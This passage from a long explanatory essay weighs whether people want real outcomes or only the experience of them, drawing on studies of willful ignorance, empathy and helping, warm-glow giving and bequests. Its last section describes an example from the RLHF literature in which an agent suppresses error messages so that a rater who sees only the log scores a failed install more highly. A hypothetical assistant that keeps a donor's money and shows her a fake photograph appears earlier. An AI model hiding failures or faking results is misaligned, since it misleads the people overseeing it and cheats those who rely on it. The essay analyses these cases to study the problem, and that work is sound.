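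However, a participant who values the other person's dollar at less than 25 cents would choose A in both situations. The information wouldn't change her choice, so if she doesn't click, she may just be selfish.

Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. About 40% avoided the information. People behaved altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they had to ask for the information than when the researchers provided it. Avoidance ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies that Grossman and Hua compared.

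If ignorance made nobody more generous, roughly 16 people in every 100 would help when told the facts but not when they had to ask for them. This is less than half of the 40 who stayed ignorant, so many of the remaining 24 or so may not have wanted to help at all.

The 16 reveal more about what people want. They would give up a dollar if they knew it would help the other person, so they aren't indifferent to the choice. But if they mainly wanted the other person to have more money, they should have clicked to find out. They may have wanted to avoid feeling selfish, which they could do by taking the $6 without knowing. They were protecting a belief about themselves, while the daughter is protecting one about her father.

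### Excuses and accidents

Participants might instead have worried about what the researchers would think of them. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the experiment double-blind, so that the researchers could not link choices to individuals, and got the same result. A good reputation is a real outcome, but these participants had little reputation at stake. They could still have cared about how they saw themselves.

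Other participants may not have paid attention. Grossman found that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose between looking and not looking, and fewer still when the default was to show them the payments. Grossman and Hua think inattention and limited memory may explain a sizable part of the ignorance in these experiments. But they also note that people readily override a default of ignorance when it no longer gives them an excuse.

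The British Psychological Society's digest of the meta-analysis describes two studies that removed the excuse in another way. Participants revealed how altruistic they thought they were before saying how willing they were to get more information. They could then no longer pretend that they would have been kinder if they had known, so they had less to gain from ignorance. In these studies 80% were willing to look, compared with the roughly 60% who usually do look. The comparison is rough, because being willing to look is not the same as looking, but it suggests that perhaps half of the ignorance depends on having an excuse.

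Some people avoid information to be kinder. Grossman and Hua cite studies in which participants chose the generous option without looking, apparently to protect themselves from temptation. This is another case of self-control, and it fits the outcome-based hypothesis. The behavior seems to be rare, and small changes to the experiment can make it disappear.

Epperson and Gerster, in *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, studied the same kind of avoidance outside these games. They found, in a laboratory experiment and in university canteens, that ignorance about farming practices led people to eat more meat from intensive farms. People who preferred to avoid free evidence responded especially strongly when they saw it, but the effect was gone within two weeks.

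The animals' conditions presumably hadn't improved in those two weeks, so someone who cared only about the animals should have kept eating less of the meat. People who changed their diet out of guilt would go back to the old one as the guilt wore off. But people may instead have forgotten, or found the old habit too hard to break, as they do with diets they follow for their own health.

### The case for ignoring mental states

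Gul and Pesendorfer would say that economists don't need to know whether guilt or dread explains any of these refusals. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), they argue that economic models describe people's choices, not what happens in their minds. An economist can treat "knowing the result" and "not knowing the result" as two more goods, and record that the daughter prefers not knowing. On this view, a reward function is only a compact description of her choices.

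A critic at Econlib (2006) agrees that two fields with entirely different subjects can't contradict each other, but he thinks Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics a separate subject by definition. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because some of its content can't be revealed by any general choice procedure.

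Even if Gul and Pesendorfer are right, experience-based and outcome-based reward still differ, because the two hypotheses predict different choices when the company offers false reassurance. An economist who cares only about choices therefore still has a reason to distinguish them. Gul and Pesendorfer's view does remove differences that no possible choice could reveal. It would also discourage a learner from treating a reward function as a description of what goes on in the daughter's head.

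But knowing that she prefers to leave a letter closed doesn't tell an economist much about her next choice. She might open it if the hospital had a better treatment, or if she already knew that the news was bad. An economist who assumes she is protecting a hopeful belief can predict her choice in both cases, and the Huntington's patients who took the test once they were certain they had the disease fit that prediction. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this assumption as a useful source of models, as long as the models were then judged by choices.

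### How much the refusals can show

If the rival explanations are wrong, each person's refusal sets a minimum for the weight that person gives to experience. In the letter example the minimum was 0.56, so the daughter could still give her father's health a weight of up to 0.44. If the operation were worth 0.25 instead of 0.6 when something was wrong, the minimum would fall to about 0.35. Many people in these studies had little to gain from looking, so their refusals are good evidence that experience matters to them, but weak evidence that it matters a lot.

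The refusals also don't show that people care only about experience. About 60% of participants in the moral experiments chose to look, and people at risk of Huntington's disease were more willing to take the test when a mistake would probably harm them more. We would expect both findings if people care about outcomes too. But concern for experience could also explain them. A participant might look because she would feel bad if she didn't, and a person might take the test because better plans would let her expect a more pleasant life.

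A better test would let the daughter help her father without hearing any bad news. Suppose the hospital offered to read the result, add a drug to his usual prescription if he needed it, and never tell her whether it had done so. If she paid for this, she would not be paying for information. But she would worry less about him afterwards, so she might be paying for her own peace of mind.

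## Helping and giving when nobody reports back

The hospital's offer to treat the father in silence resembles psychology experiments that test why people help strangers. Helpers may want the stranger to be better off, or they may want relief, pride or a share in the stranger's joy. The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades arguing that some helpers want the stranger to be better off.

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, call a motive *altruistic* if its ultimate goal is to increase another person's welfare, and *egoistic* if it is to increase one's own. A goal is ultimate if the person wants it for itself and not as a means to something else. Batson's *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that feeling sympathy, compassion or tenderness for someone in need produces an altruistic motive. He didn't think that all help is altruistic.

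Egoistic and altruistic motives, like selfishness and kindness, don't exactly match experience-based and outcome-based reward, but the egoistic motives that gave Batson the most trouble are desires for feelings. Altruistic motives are harder to classify because Batson and Shaw define a goal as a desired change in the person's *experienced* world, which doesn't distinguish a helper who wants a stranger to recover from one who wants to believe that the stranger has recovered.

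### Separating the feeling from the help

Batson and Shaw explain their method with a story about two colleagues. One morning Suzie is unusually attentive to Frank, who wonders whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert. At lunchtime her father sends her two tickets. If she then walks past Frank to invite John, Frank learns that she wanted the concert. Her attentiveness that morning fit either motive, like one equation with two unknowns. The tickets added a second equation because she could now go to the concert without Frank.

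To apply this to helping, researchers list the feelings a helper might want. For each feeling, they set up a situation in which people can get it without helping, or can't get it by helping.

| What the helper might be after | What the researchers arrange | What people should do if that is all they want |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from watching someone suffer | They can leave without helping | Leave |
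| Avoiding other people's disapproval | Nobody will know if they refuse | Refuse |
| Avoiding guilt | They have a good excuse to refuse | Refuse |
| Pride in having helped | The problem goes away before they can help | Feel disappointed |
| Relief from sadness | Something else will cheer them up anyway | Refuse |
| Joy at the other person's recovery | They will never hear what happened | Refuse |

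Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981) ran the best-known test of the first motive in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* They had 44 women students watch another student, Elaine, who seemed to be getting painful electric shocks. (Elaine was acting.) To vary how much empathy the students felt, the researchers told half of them that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, and the other half that they were very different. Some students expected to watch only two of Elaine's ten trials, while others expected to watch them all. The researchers then asked each student whether she would take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place. These are the percentages who agreed:

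| | Could leave after two trials | Had to watch all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different from them | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar to them | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine seemed different from them, most students helped only if they would otherwise have had to keep watching her. When she seemed similar, an easy exit did not have this effect. Each group had only 11 women, so one woman choosing differently would change the percentage who helped by nine points. But Batson and Shaw report that across more than half a dozen experiments of this design, an easy exit reduced helping only among people who felt mainly distress rather than empathy.

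But a student who leaves the room still believes that Elaine is getting shocks. If the student wants to believe that Elaine is all right, leaving won't achieve that, and taking the shocks in Elaine's place may be the best way to do so. The experiment therefore counts against the hypothesis that students help to get relief from watching, but not against the hypothesis that they help to get some other experience.

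Later researchers tried to address this problem by varying how easily people expected to stop thinking about the victim. People who felt empathy still helped more, even when they expected it to be easy to stop. I find this more persuasive than the original result, because someone who wanted only peace of mind could expect to get it easily by refusing. But the result has the same confound as the experience machine, because refusing may feel bad at the time, even if the feeling soon passes.

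### Guilt and pride

To test whether people help in order to avoid guilt, Batson's team gave some of them an excuse not to help. In one study, students could pledge time to help a young woman in need, on a form that showed how seven other students had answered. Refusing would look mean if five of the seven had pledged, but normal if only two had. Students who felt little empathy pledged less often when only two others had, but those who felt a lot of empathy pledged at a high rate either way.

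A cleverer study offered people a chance to take a victim's shocks, but only if they first passed a qualifying test. The researchers told some people that most students pass the test and told others that most fail. Someone who wanted only to avoid guilt could volunteer for the hard test and then not try, since nobody could blame her for failing. People with little empathy did worse when the test was supposed to be hard, while people with a lot of empathy did better, presumably because they thought they would have to try harder to pass.

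This is good evidence against guilt as the only motive, since effort is harder to fake than an offer. But a volunteer who failed would have had to think about the victim's shocks, so someone who wanted peace of mind about the victim would have had the same reason to try.

To test whether people help in order to feel proud, the researchers told participants that they would be able to save someone from shocks without giving anything up. Some then learned that, by chance, the person was no longer going to be shocked, so they had nothing to do. If they had been looking forward to feeling proud, this should have disappointed them. But people with a lot of empathy felt better whenever the victim was safe, whether or not they had helped.

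So their mood depended on what they believed about the victim, not on their own part in the rescue. Both hypotheses about the daughter predict this. She would be glad to hear that a neighbour had taken her father his pills, whether she wanted him to be well or wanted to believe he was.

In another study, people named the colours of printed words while they decided whether to help a young woman whose parents had died. People are slower to name the colour of a word that relates to what is on their mind. Among those with a lot of empathy, the ones who helped were slower on words such as LOSS and ADOPT, but not on words such as PROUD or GUILT. This suggests they were thinking about the woman rather than praise or blame. But someone who helped to get relief from the thought of her troubles would also be thinking about her.

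### Helping without hearing the result

In 1989 Kyle Smith, Jack Keating and Ezra Stotland proposed that people who feel empathy help in order to share the other person's joy. None of the studies of guilt and pride had tested this, because people can enjoy good news about a victim no matter who brought it about. Smith and his colleagues tested it by telling some potential helpers that they would hear how things turned out and others that they would not. If helpers want to share the joy, empathy should increase helping only when they expect to hear the outcome.

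According to Batson and Shaw, the results depend on how the participants are grouped. Smith and his colleagues first compared the group in which they had tried to produce high empathy with the group in which they had tried to produce low empathy. The high-empathy group helped more whether or not people expected to hear back, which counts against the shared-joy account. But a check suggested that the attempt to vary empathy had failed, so the researchers regrouped people by how much more empathy than distress they reported. In that comparison, empathy made no difference to helping when people didn't expect to hear back, as the shared-joy account predicts. Batson and Shaw doubted that the self-reports were reliable, but they didn't have much confidence in the original comparison either.

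Batson's team then ran three experiments of its own, reported in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). In the first, women with high or low empathy could help a young woman, and only some of them expected to hear whether she had improved. The results again fitted the empathy-altruism hypothesis and not the shared-joy account.

An invented example shows how much this can settle. Suppose a student thinks that the young woman will recover with probability 0.3 if left alone and 0.8 if the student helps. The burden of helping subtracts 0.2 from whatever value the student gains. Either the student will never hear the result, or she will hear it only if she helps. She might want the recovery itself, the joy of hearing about it, or a confident belief that it has happened. Each is worth up to 1 to her, and the value of the belief is proportional to her confidence.

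| What she wants | Value of helping if she will hear | Value of helping if she won't hear |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's recovery | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Joy at hearing of it | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Confidence that the woman has recovered | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A student who wants the joy of hearing the result should refuse to help if she won't hear it. One who wants to feel confident should still help, because helping immediately raises her confidence from 0.3 to 0.8, and under Bayes' rule hearing the result wouldn't change that on average. The no-feedback experiments can therefore distinguish wanting the outcome from wanting the joy, but not from wanting the confidence. The same is true of the daughter's example, in which the hospital sends no news.

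The other two experiments took away the chance to help. People heard an interview with someone in need, then chose between a second interview with the same person and an interview with someone else. The researchers had told them that the person had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of having substantially improved by the second interview. People seeking shared joy should have chosen the second interview more often as that chance rose. People with high empathy chose it more often than those with low empathy, but their interest didn't rise with the chance of improvement. If anything, interest rose among people with low empathy.

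Batson and Shaw take this as support for altruism, and it does count against the idea that the listeners were seeking joy. But listeners who cared only about the person's welfare would have had no use for news they couldn't act on, so their interest looks more like a wish to know.

Some desires to know the truth also fit the pattern of choices. Suppose a listener's peace of mind is the square of her confidence, as in one version of the daughter's unopened letter. If the chance of improvement is p, hearing the truth raises her expected peace of mind from p² to p, a gain of p(1 − p). The gain is 0.16 at a chance of 20%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.16 at 80%. She would therefore be equally keen to listen at 20% and at 80%, even though she wants only an experience.

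### Cialdini's two rival accounts

The psychologist Robert Cialdini argued in 1987 that people who feel empathy are also sad, and that they help because helping cheers them up. If so, they should stop helping when they expect to feel better anyway. Mark Schaller and Cialdini tested this in 1988 by leading some people to expect an experience that would improve their mood. They claimed support for the sadness account but admitted that the evidence was weak. The amount of help people offered fitted that account somewhat better than Batson's, but the number of people who helped fitted Batson's at least as well.

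Batson's team used much the same design in two studies in 1989. In one, participants could take shocks in another student's place, and in the other they could spend time helping a woman who was raising her orphaned brother and sister. Both results favoured altruism. Batson and Shaw concluded that the sadness account was probably wrong, but added that they might be wrong themselves.

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) later proposed a very different account in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*. They suggested that people help those they feel close to because they see part of themselves in the other person, a feeling they called *oneness*. They asked 90 students to imagine that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative had just been evicted. The students chose how much they would help, from nothing to letting the person live with them rent-free,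 and rated their empathy, distress and sadness. To measure oneness, the researchers asked how far the students would call themselves and the other person "we", and which of seven pairs of overlapping circles best showed the relationship.

Empathy predicted willingness to help, but it predicted almost nothing once the researchers accounted for oneness. Oneness explained 30% of the variation in willingness that no other measure could explain, while empathy explained less than half of 1%. A second study and a third, with 263 students, found the same pattern for other kinds of need, including help making a phone call.

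These students only said what they would do, which is much easier than taking shocks. The circles may also measure closeness in general, and people who feel close to someone have many reasons to offer a spare room, including duty, gratitude and love. Batson had doubted that people ever really merge themselves with others, and in 1997 his team published experiments in which merging did not account for the effect of empathy.

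The dispute over oneness matters less for a machine trying to learn what the daughter wants than it did for the psychologists. If she thinks of her father as part of herself, her wish for him to be well may be selfish in Cialdini's sense. But she still wants him to actually be well, and a fake video call wouldn't achieve that. In the second study, students imagined that a friend or relative had died and left two children without a home. Those who felt more at one with that person were more willing to help the children, although the person would never know.

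Cialdini and colleagues also criticised Batson's whole strategy of ruling out egoistic motives one at a time, in different situations. I think this objection is the more serious one. Suppose a student wants both to avoid guilt and to stop worrying about the victim, and either want is enough to make her help. She will still help if an experiment removes only the guilt or only the worry, because the other motive remains. Each result seems to rule out one selfish motive, even though she only ever wanted to feel better.

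Cialdini and colleagues tried to deal with this by measuring several motives at once and separating them statistically. This method depends on people rating their own motives accurately. A better experiment would remove the feelings all at once by offering people a good excuse to refuse, telling them they would soon forget the victim, and promising never to report the result to them.

### Whether empathy increases helping

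More recent experiments have produced conflicting results on an earlier step in Batson's argument, that raising people's empathy makes them more helpful. Two used the *dictator game*, in which one person receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports that a widely used exercise in taking the other person's perspective did not make people give more. *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* reports a large effect, with people giving away over 70% of their money after the researchers aroused their empathy.

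The two studies aroused empathy in different ways. In the experiment with the large effect, participants saw the recipients suffering and felt empathy for them in particular. This fits Batson's hypothesis, which concerns people in need, not recipients in general. But participants may also have given to relieve their own discomfort at seeing the suffering, so the study is better evidence that empathy can increase giving than of why it does.

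In *Empathy and Prosocial Learning*, 1,188 people in three experiments tried to learn which choices would benefit real people in need. Attempts to raise their empathy had no effect on how well they learned. Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets state their main finding in their title, *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*. If brief instructions often fail to change how much empathy people feel, a study that finds no effect on helping may not have tested the hypothesis. But the successes from the 1980s also look less reliable, particularly those with 11 people per group.

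### Warm glow

Economists reached the same question by studying charity. In papers published in 1989 and 1990, James Andreoni distinguished two reasons for giving. A *pure altruist* cares about how much the charity receives in total, whoever gives it. Someone who gives for the *warm glow* gets satisfaction from her own gift. Andreoni called a person with both motives an *impure altruist*.

The two motives predict different reactions to other people's gifts. Let m be a donor's income, g her gift, H what others give, and G = g + H the charity's total. She keeps x = m − g for herself, so

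x + G = m + H.

A pure altruist cares only about x and G, so she behaves as if she had m + H to divide between herself and the charity. Suppose she always wants the charity to have 20% of that sum. If she has $100 and others give $10, she wants the charity to have $22 and gives $12. If others give one dollar more, she wants it to have $22.20 and gives $11.20, which is 80 cents less. She cuts her gift by less than the full dollar because the extra dollar in effect makes her slightly richer.

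If the government takes that extra dollar from her in tax and passes it to the charity, m + H stays at $110. She still wants the charity to have $22, so she gives $11, a dollar less. Economists call this complete *crowding out*.

Someone who gives only for the warm glow doesn't care about H. If she gives 12% of her $100 income, she gives $12 whatever others do. The one-dollar tax cuts her gift by only 12 cents, to $11.88. An impure altruist cuts her gift by more than that but by less than a pure altruist would, so one measurement of crowding out might seem to show how much of each motive a person has.

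But an impure altruist's crowding out also depends on how much others already give. Suppose a donor has $46 and chooses her gift to maximise

ln x + 0.4 ln G + 0.1 ln g,

where the last term is the warm glow. (The logarithms mean that each further dollar matters less than the one before.) If others give $4, she gives about $13.30. Moving a dollar from her income to the charity lowers her gift by 79 cents. If others give $28, she gives only about $7, and moving a dollar lowers her gift by just 32 cents. The charity now needs her money less, but her warm glow still depends on her own gift, and it becomes more precious to her as that gift shrinks. A researcher who measured her only once could think her a near-pure altruist or a person who gives mostly for the glow, depending on how much others had given.

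Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie (2017) designed their experiment around this point in *Why Do People Give?* They paired each participant with a child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. The participant could give money to buy books for the child, on top of a fixed amount from a foundation. The researchers measured crowding out when the foundation gave little and again when it gave much more.

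Crowding out was weaker when the foundation gave more, as the theory of impure altruism predicts. With pure altruists, crowding out would have been complete at both levels. The change also let the researchers estimate altruism and warm glow separately, and they found that altruism explained most of the giving and warm glow was weak. This may not hold for every charity. One donor can make a visible difference to one child's bookshelf, but a $12 gift to a large charity changes its total so little that warm glow may be the main reason to give.

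### What a learner can take from a mixed result

A reward learner could use these estimates to predict how a donor will respond to a new tax or a new benefactor. It should also learn not to assume a fixed amount of crowding out, since the amount changes with what others give. But "altruism" in these models means caring about the charity's total. Donors can care about the total, or about their own part in it, in two ways:

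| | She wants a fact | She wants a feeling |
|---|---|---|
| About the total | The child has books | She believes that the child has books |
| About her own gift | She helped the child | She feels generous |

Crowding out distinguishes the rows of this table but not the columns. Suppose a donor wants only to believe that the child has books. If the foundation tells her that it has already paid for most of them, she believes it and gives less, as she would if she cared about the books themselves. Her belief changes with the total provided, just as the daughter's belief changes with her father's health in an ordinary week.

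The warm glow isn't necessarily an experience either, despite its name. Someone may want to be the person who helped, just as someone might turn down Nozick's result machine because she wants to look after her father herself. A donor with this motive would keep giving when others gave more, and so would a donor who enjoyed feeling generous. Economists can put both motives in the same term of the formula because they predict the same gifts.

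An assistant that managed a donor's giving would need to know whether she wants real outcomes or only the feelings that come with them. Suppose it kept her $12 for her instead of donating it, and showed her a convincing fake photograph of a child with new books. It has cheated her and the child if she wants a real outcome, but saved her $12 if she wants only the feelings. Her past donations are consistent with both motives, provided the charities were honest. Gifts whose results the donor will not live to see, such as money left in a will, could provide more evidence.

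## Wills and savings for after one's death

A will takes effect only when the person who wrote it can no longer find out what happened. A father plans to leave his house and savings to his daughter. He will never see her move in or pay off her debts. If he goes without things now so that she will have more after he dies, he seems to want something beyond his own experience.

The outcome-based hypothesis predicts such sacrifices directly. The experience-based hypothesis has to find something he gets while he is alive. He may take comfort in believing that she will be all right, or feel proud of leaving something behind. He may also hope for gratitude. Lockwood (2018), in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, uses the term *strategic bequest* for an inheritance that people exchange for services from their heirs. A father who hints that the house depends on regular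 visits is buying company. (He would also give a learner a third explanation for his daughter's Sunday drives.)

A person gives up very little by signing a will, since he can't use the money after his death. The spending he gives up while alive is better evidence of whether he wants real outcomes, so economists have looked at how retired people spend their savings.

### Two reasons to spend slowly

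Many retired people spend much less than simple economic models predict and die with substantial savings. They may want to leave money to their heirs, or they may fear needing expensive care. Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving*, report that between a third and a half of older Americans will spend time in a nursing home, where a year in a private room costs $92,000 on average.

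Suppose the father has $200,000 to divide between his remaining healthy years and whatever comes after them. There is a 25% chance that he will then need private care, which will use up everything he has saved. Otherwise he will die without needing care, and his daughter will inherit the savings. If he spends c and saves s, he chooses them to maximise

ln c + 0.75·a·ln s + 0.25·k·ln s,

where a is the weight he puts on leaving her money and k is the weight he puts on good care for himself. He saves exactly half, $100,000, whenever

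0.75a + 0.25k = 1.

A father who values only the inheritance (a = 1.33, k = 0) and one who values only his own care (a = 0, k = 4) both save $100,000. Seeing what becomes of the money doesn't distinguish them either, because each leaves $100,000 three times in four. Economists call the second father's bequest an *accidental bequest*, since he never wanted to leave anything.

The rest of the time, each father spends his savings on care. The first might have preferred to keep the money for his daughter and use Medicaid, the public programme that pays for care for Americans who can't afford it. But a single person must use up nearly all his assets before Medicaid will pay. *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?* (Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues, 2007) points out that large care bills can therefore be as accidental as large bequests.

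They found the same ambiguity in a much more detailed model. In one example, a healthy woman of 65 has an income of $25,000 and savings of $80,000 but spends only $12,000 a year. She may be saving because she badly wants to leave money or because she dreads public care, even if she cares little about the other. Based on spending alone, more than 90% of the 268 single people they studied most closely could have had little or no wish to leave money. The main exceptions were wealthy people who spent very little. They were never likely to depend on Medicaid, so fear of it couldn't explain their saving.

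Comparing people with and without children may not show whether people save in order to leave money. In 1987 the economist Michael Hurd found that both groups ran down their savings at about the same rate, and researchers generally took this as evidence against a wish to leave money. But the estimates by Ameriks and colleagues suggest that parents save more for their heirs, while people without children save more out of fear of public care, perhaps because they have no family to rely on.

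### The locked boxes

To separate the two motives, the team wrote what they called *strategic survey questions*, which asked people to make imaginary choices where the motives would lead to different answers. The team included Andrew Caplin, who had earlier modelled anticipatory feelings. In September 2006 they surveyed 938 older Americans online, most of them retired, and the *Journal of Finance* published the final article in 2011.

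In one question, the respondent wins $100,000 and must divide it between two locked boxes. Money in the first box goes to her heirs when she dies. Money in the second can pay only for private long-term care. About 32% of people split the $100,000 evenly, but only 17% did so when the prize was $250,000. About 13% put everything in the box for heirs both times, and about as many put everything in the box for care.

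In another question, respondents imagine that they are 85, have $200,000, and will spend their last year of life in a care home. They can use Medicaid and leave the full $200,000, or pay $50,000 for a private home and leave $150,000. Most respondents (83%) chose the private home.

In the father's case, an answer of this kind gives a second equation, as the concert tickets did in Batson and Shaw's story. Suppose he too has one year left, is certain to need care, and must divide his money between that care and his daughter. With the same weights as before, he leaves her a share of a/(a + k). If he leaves her a quarter, k must be three times a. Only a = 0.67 and k = 2 fit both this answer and his earlier saving.

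Ameriks and colleagues did this for each of the 268 people and reached a single estimate for 238 of them. They measured the wish to leave money roughly in years of the person's own spending, counting only spending above $6,000 a year. More than a quarter scored over 40, and fewer than half scored under 10. The wish was about as strong among the middle class as among the rich. Fear of public care varied just as widely. More than half thought a year on Medicaid was as bad as a year on less than $10,000, while about 30% hardly minded it.

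These answers are about imaginary money, and people might not act on them with real money. The locked boxes are also harder to interpret when someone is rich. A rich woman who can already afford any care she might need has no use for the second box, so she may fill the first even if she cares little about her heirs. The researchers allowed for each person's wealth in their estimates, and the question about the last year of life avoids the problem by giving everyone the same $200,000.

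### Gratitude and the joy of giving

The locked boxes do rule out the experience of heirs being grateful for the money or visiting more often because of it. The questionnaire, reprinted in *Internet Appendix for “The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?”* (2010), told people not to let anyone know about the prize. Yet people with children still put an average of 48.5% of the $100,000 in the box for heirs, and people without children put in 31.5%. If people took the secrecy rule seriously, strategic bequests can't be the whole explanation.

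Pride is harder to rule out as a motive for bequests. Economists usually model bequests with a version of Andreoni's warm glow, in which the giver values the amount she leaves, not what it does for her heirs. One reason is that Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff, cited by Ameriks and colleagues, found that parents don't cut their gifts when their children's long-term income rises. A parent who wanted only for the children to be comfortable would give less once they needed less. These parents seem to want to give, either for the sake of having given or for the feeling it brings.

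The formula can be read as rewarding either an outcome or an experience. It adds the value of the bequest in the year of death, when the giver can no longer feel anything, so read literally, it is an outcome-based reward function. But the economists who use it call it "warm glow" or "joy of giving", and Lockwood writes that people with a bequest motive value "the prospect" of leaving wealth to their heirs. People can enjoy a prospect only while they are alive. The economists don't need to choose between these readings, because the predicted savings are the same under both.

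### Evidence from insurance and illness

Lockwood separated the motives without using imaginary choices, by looking at who buys long-term care insurance. Suppose the father saves only because he fears a care bill. Insurance that paid $100,000 if he needed care would cost him about $30,500 at the average American mark-up. He could then spend about $169,500 on his healthy years instead of $100,000, so he should find the insurance very attractive. If he wants his daughter to inherit, he has less reason to buy it, because she gets whatever savings he doesn't need.

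Only about 10% of Americans aged 65 and over have long-term care insurance. Lockwood found that models in which people have no wish to leave money behind could match either how much people save or how few buy this insurance, but not both. When he made the people in these models fearful enough to save as much as real people do, far too many of them bought insurance. A model in which people want to leave money, especially once they are fairly well off, matched both.

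However, people may have turned down the insurance because it was bad. Insurers contest many claims and would reject 12% to 23% of 65-year-olds who applied. Ameriks and colleagues (2020) argue that poor insurance products can make people look less worried about care than they are.

Kaji and Manresa (2025), in *Why Do the Elderly Save?*, instead used illness to distinguish saving for oneself from saving to leave money to others. A man whose health fails can expect fewer years of medical bills, so he has less reason to save for them, but he has as much reason as before to leave money. Among better-off single men, those whose health got worse ran down their savings much faster than those who stayed healthy, which suggests that many had been saving for themselves. Kaji and Manresa estimate that the wish to leave money explains 13% to 19% of savings late in life at every income level.

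A 2020 study by Ameriks and colleagues found a larger role for the wish to leave money to heirs. They asked 1,241 single clients of the investment company Vanguard to divide money between care in their last year of life and their heirs. At every level of spending, an extra dollar was worth more to people for care than for a bequest. But when the researchers simulated whole retirements, the two motives contributed about equally to saving. These results are compatible because everyone dies but many people never need care.

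Wealth and marriage may explain some of the disagreement. *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?* (De Nardi, French and colleagues, 2025) finds that most households save more for medical costs than for bequests, but that couples and richer households, who hold most of the wealth, do the opposite. *Auctioning Annuities* (2020) estimates that about 40% of the retirees it covers place no value on leaving a bequest. *Longevity, Health and Housing Risks Management in Retirement* (Michaud and St-Amour, 2026) counts bequest motives among several reasons why few people in Canada buy annuities, which pay an income for life and leave nothing to heirs.

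A learner can infer from this that many people want to leave money and many others don't, and that it shouldn't use the size of an estate to infer whether someone wanted to leave one. The evidence still doesn't show whether those who want to leave money want their heirs to be better off or want to believe that they will be.

### Paying for a false assurance

When the father sets money aside, he immediately becomes more confident that his daughter will have enough. Both hypotheses therefore predict that he will save, just as both predict her Sunday visits. His death prevents only the experiences that depend on the result, such as watching her enjoy the house.

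To test the reply that the father is paying for comfort, we would have to offer him the comfort by itself. Suppose he would pay up to $10,000 to set up a trust for his daughter. His lawyer offers instead to draw up flawless papers for a trust that doesn't exist, and the father will forget that they are fake. He will feel as reassured as if the trust were real, but his daughter will get nothing. He should be willing to pay up to $10,000 for this too if he wants only comfort, and nothing if he wants only for her to have the money.

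If reactions to Nozick's machine are any guide, most people would probably refuse to pay nearly as much for a false belief that their heirs will get money as they would to actually leave it to them. But the surveys on bequests don't test this. Ameriks and colleagues varied how much money went to the heirs, and the giver always believed the truth about it. Someone who chose to leave money to her heirs could therefore expect to feel good about it for the rest of her life.

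A refusal would also be hard to interpret, because the father might just not want to lose part of his memory. Researchers could deal with this by adding the opposite offer, a real trust that he forgets setting up. His daughter would get the money, but he would die believing he had left her none.

| | He believes that she will get the money | He believes that she will get nothing |
|---|---|---|
| She gets the money | Ordinary trust | Forgotten trust |
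| She gets nothing | False assurance | No trust |

Let the ordinary trust be worth 1 to him and no trust 0, and let w be the weight he puts on his belief. If forgetting bothers him by an amount d, the false assurance is worth w − d and the forgotten trust is worth 1 − w − d. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2w − 1, because d cancels out. Suppose he would pay $10,000 for the ordinary trust, $1,000 for the false assurance and $5,000 for the forgotten trust. The last two are then worth 0.1 and 0.5, so w is 0.3 and d is 0.2. A researcher who had asked only about the false assurance would have put w at 0.1 and greatly underestimated how much he cares about comfort.

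Guilt wouldn't cancel in this way. The father might feel ashamed while agreeing to cheat his daughter and generous while agreeing to the forgotten trust, and both feelings would make him look as if he cared about outcomes. Researchers could check for this by varying how long he expects to live. The shame and generosity would last only until he forgot the choice, but the comfort of the false assurance would last until he died. If comfort matters to him, he should be more inclined to choose the false assurance when he expects to live another twenty years than when he expects to live another month.

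Nobody can erase a memory on demand, so the test would have to be a questionnaire. Older people can handle one this complicated. In their 2020 study, Ameriks and colleagues quizzed participants on the rules of each imaginary choice before letting them answer, and the vast majority got almost everything right. The same survey could include a third locked box, containing money that would never reach the heirs and papers that would convince the giver that it would.

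## Training AI on ratings from people who cannot see the result

Someone who sees only convincing documents can't tell whether the money will reach the heirs. People who rate an AI system's work are often in the same position, because they see a record of what the system did but not the result.

Developers usually train AI systems on such ratings using *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, learns from people's comparisons to give higher scores to whatever they tend to pick, on the assumption that they choose as the Boltzmann model describes. Developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. Some newer methods learn from the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

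Training AI on human ratings works in principle if the raters see everything that matters. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that unlimited comparisons would then determine the total reward of every possible history, apart from a constant that affects no decision. But users can give a chatbot's answer a thumbs up without opening the web pages it read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF learns from raters who see only part of what happened.

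### An agent that can hide its errors

In the paper's main example, an AI agent has to install drivers for a computer's graphics card, and then CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the card. The rater sees only a log of successes and errors, not the computer itself. The agent can add a short instruction to a command so that the computer discards any error messages.

Installing the drivers is worth 1 to the rater. Installing CUDA as well adds 10, and a failed attempt takes away 5, or 6 if the agent hides the failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. The agent then does best by trying it and leaving any errors in the log, which is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5.

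If the agent hides a failure, the log shows one success and then nothing, just as it would if the agent had stopped after the drivers. The rater thinks these two cases are equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and hiding a failure is worth −5, so she values the log at −2. She prefers it to a log that openly reports a failure, which is worth −4.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
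|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
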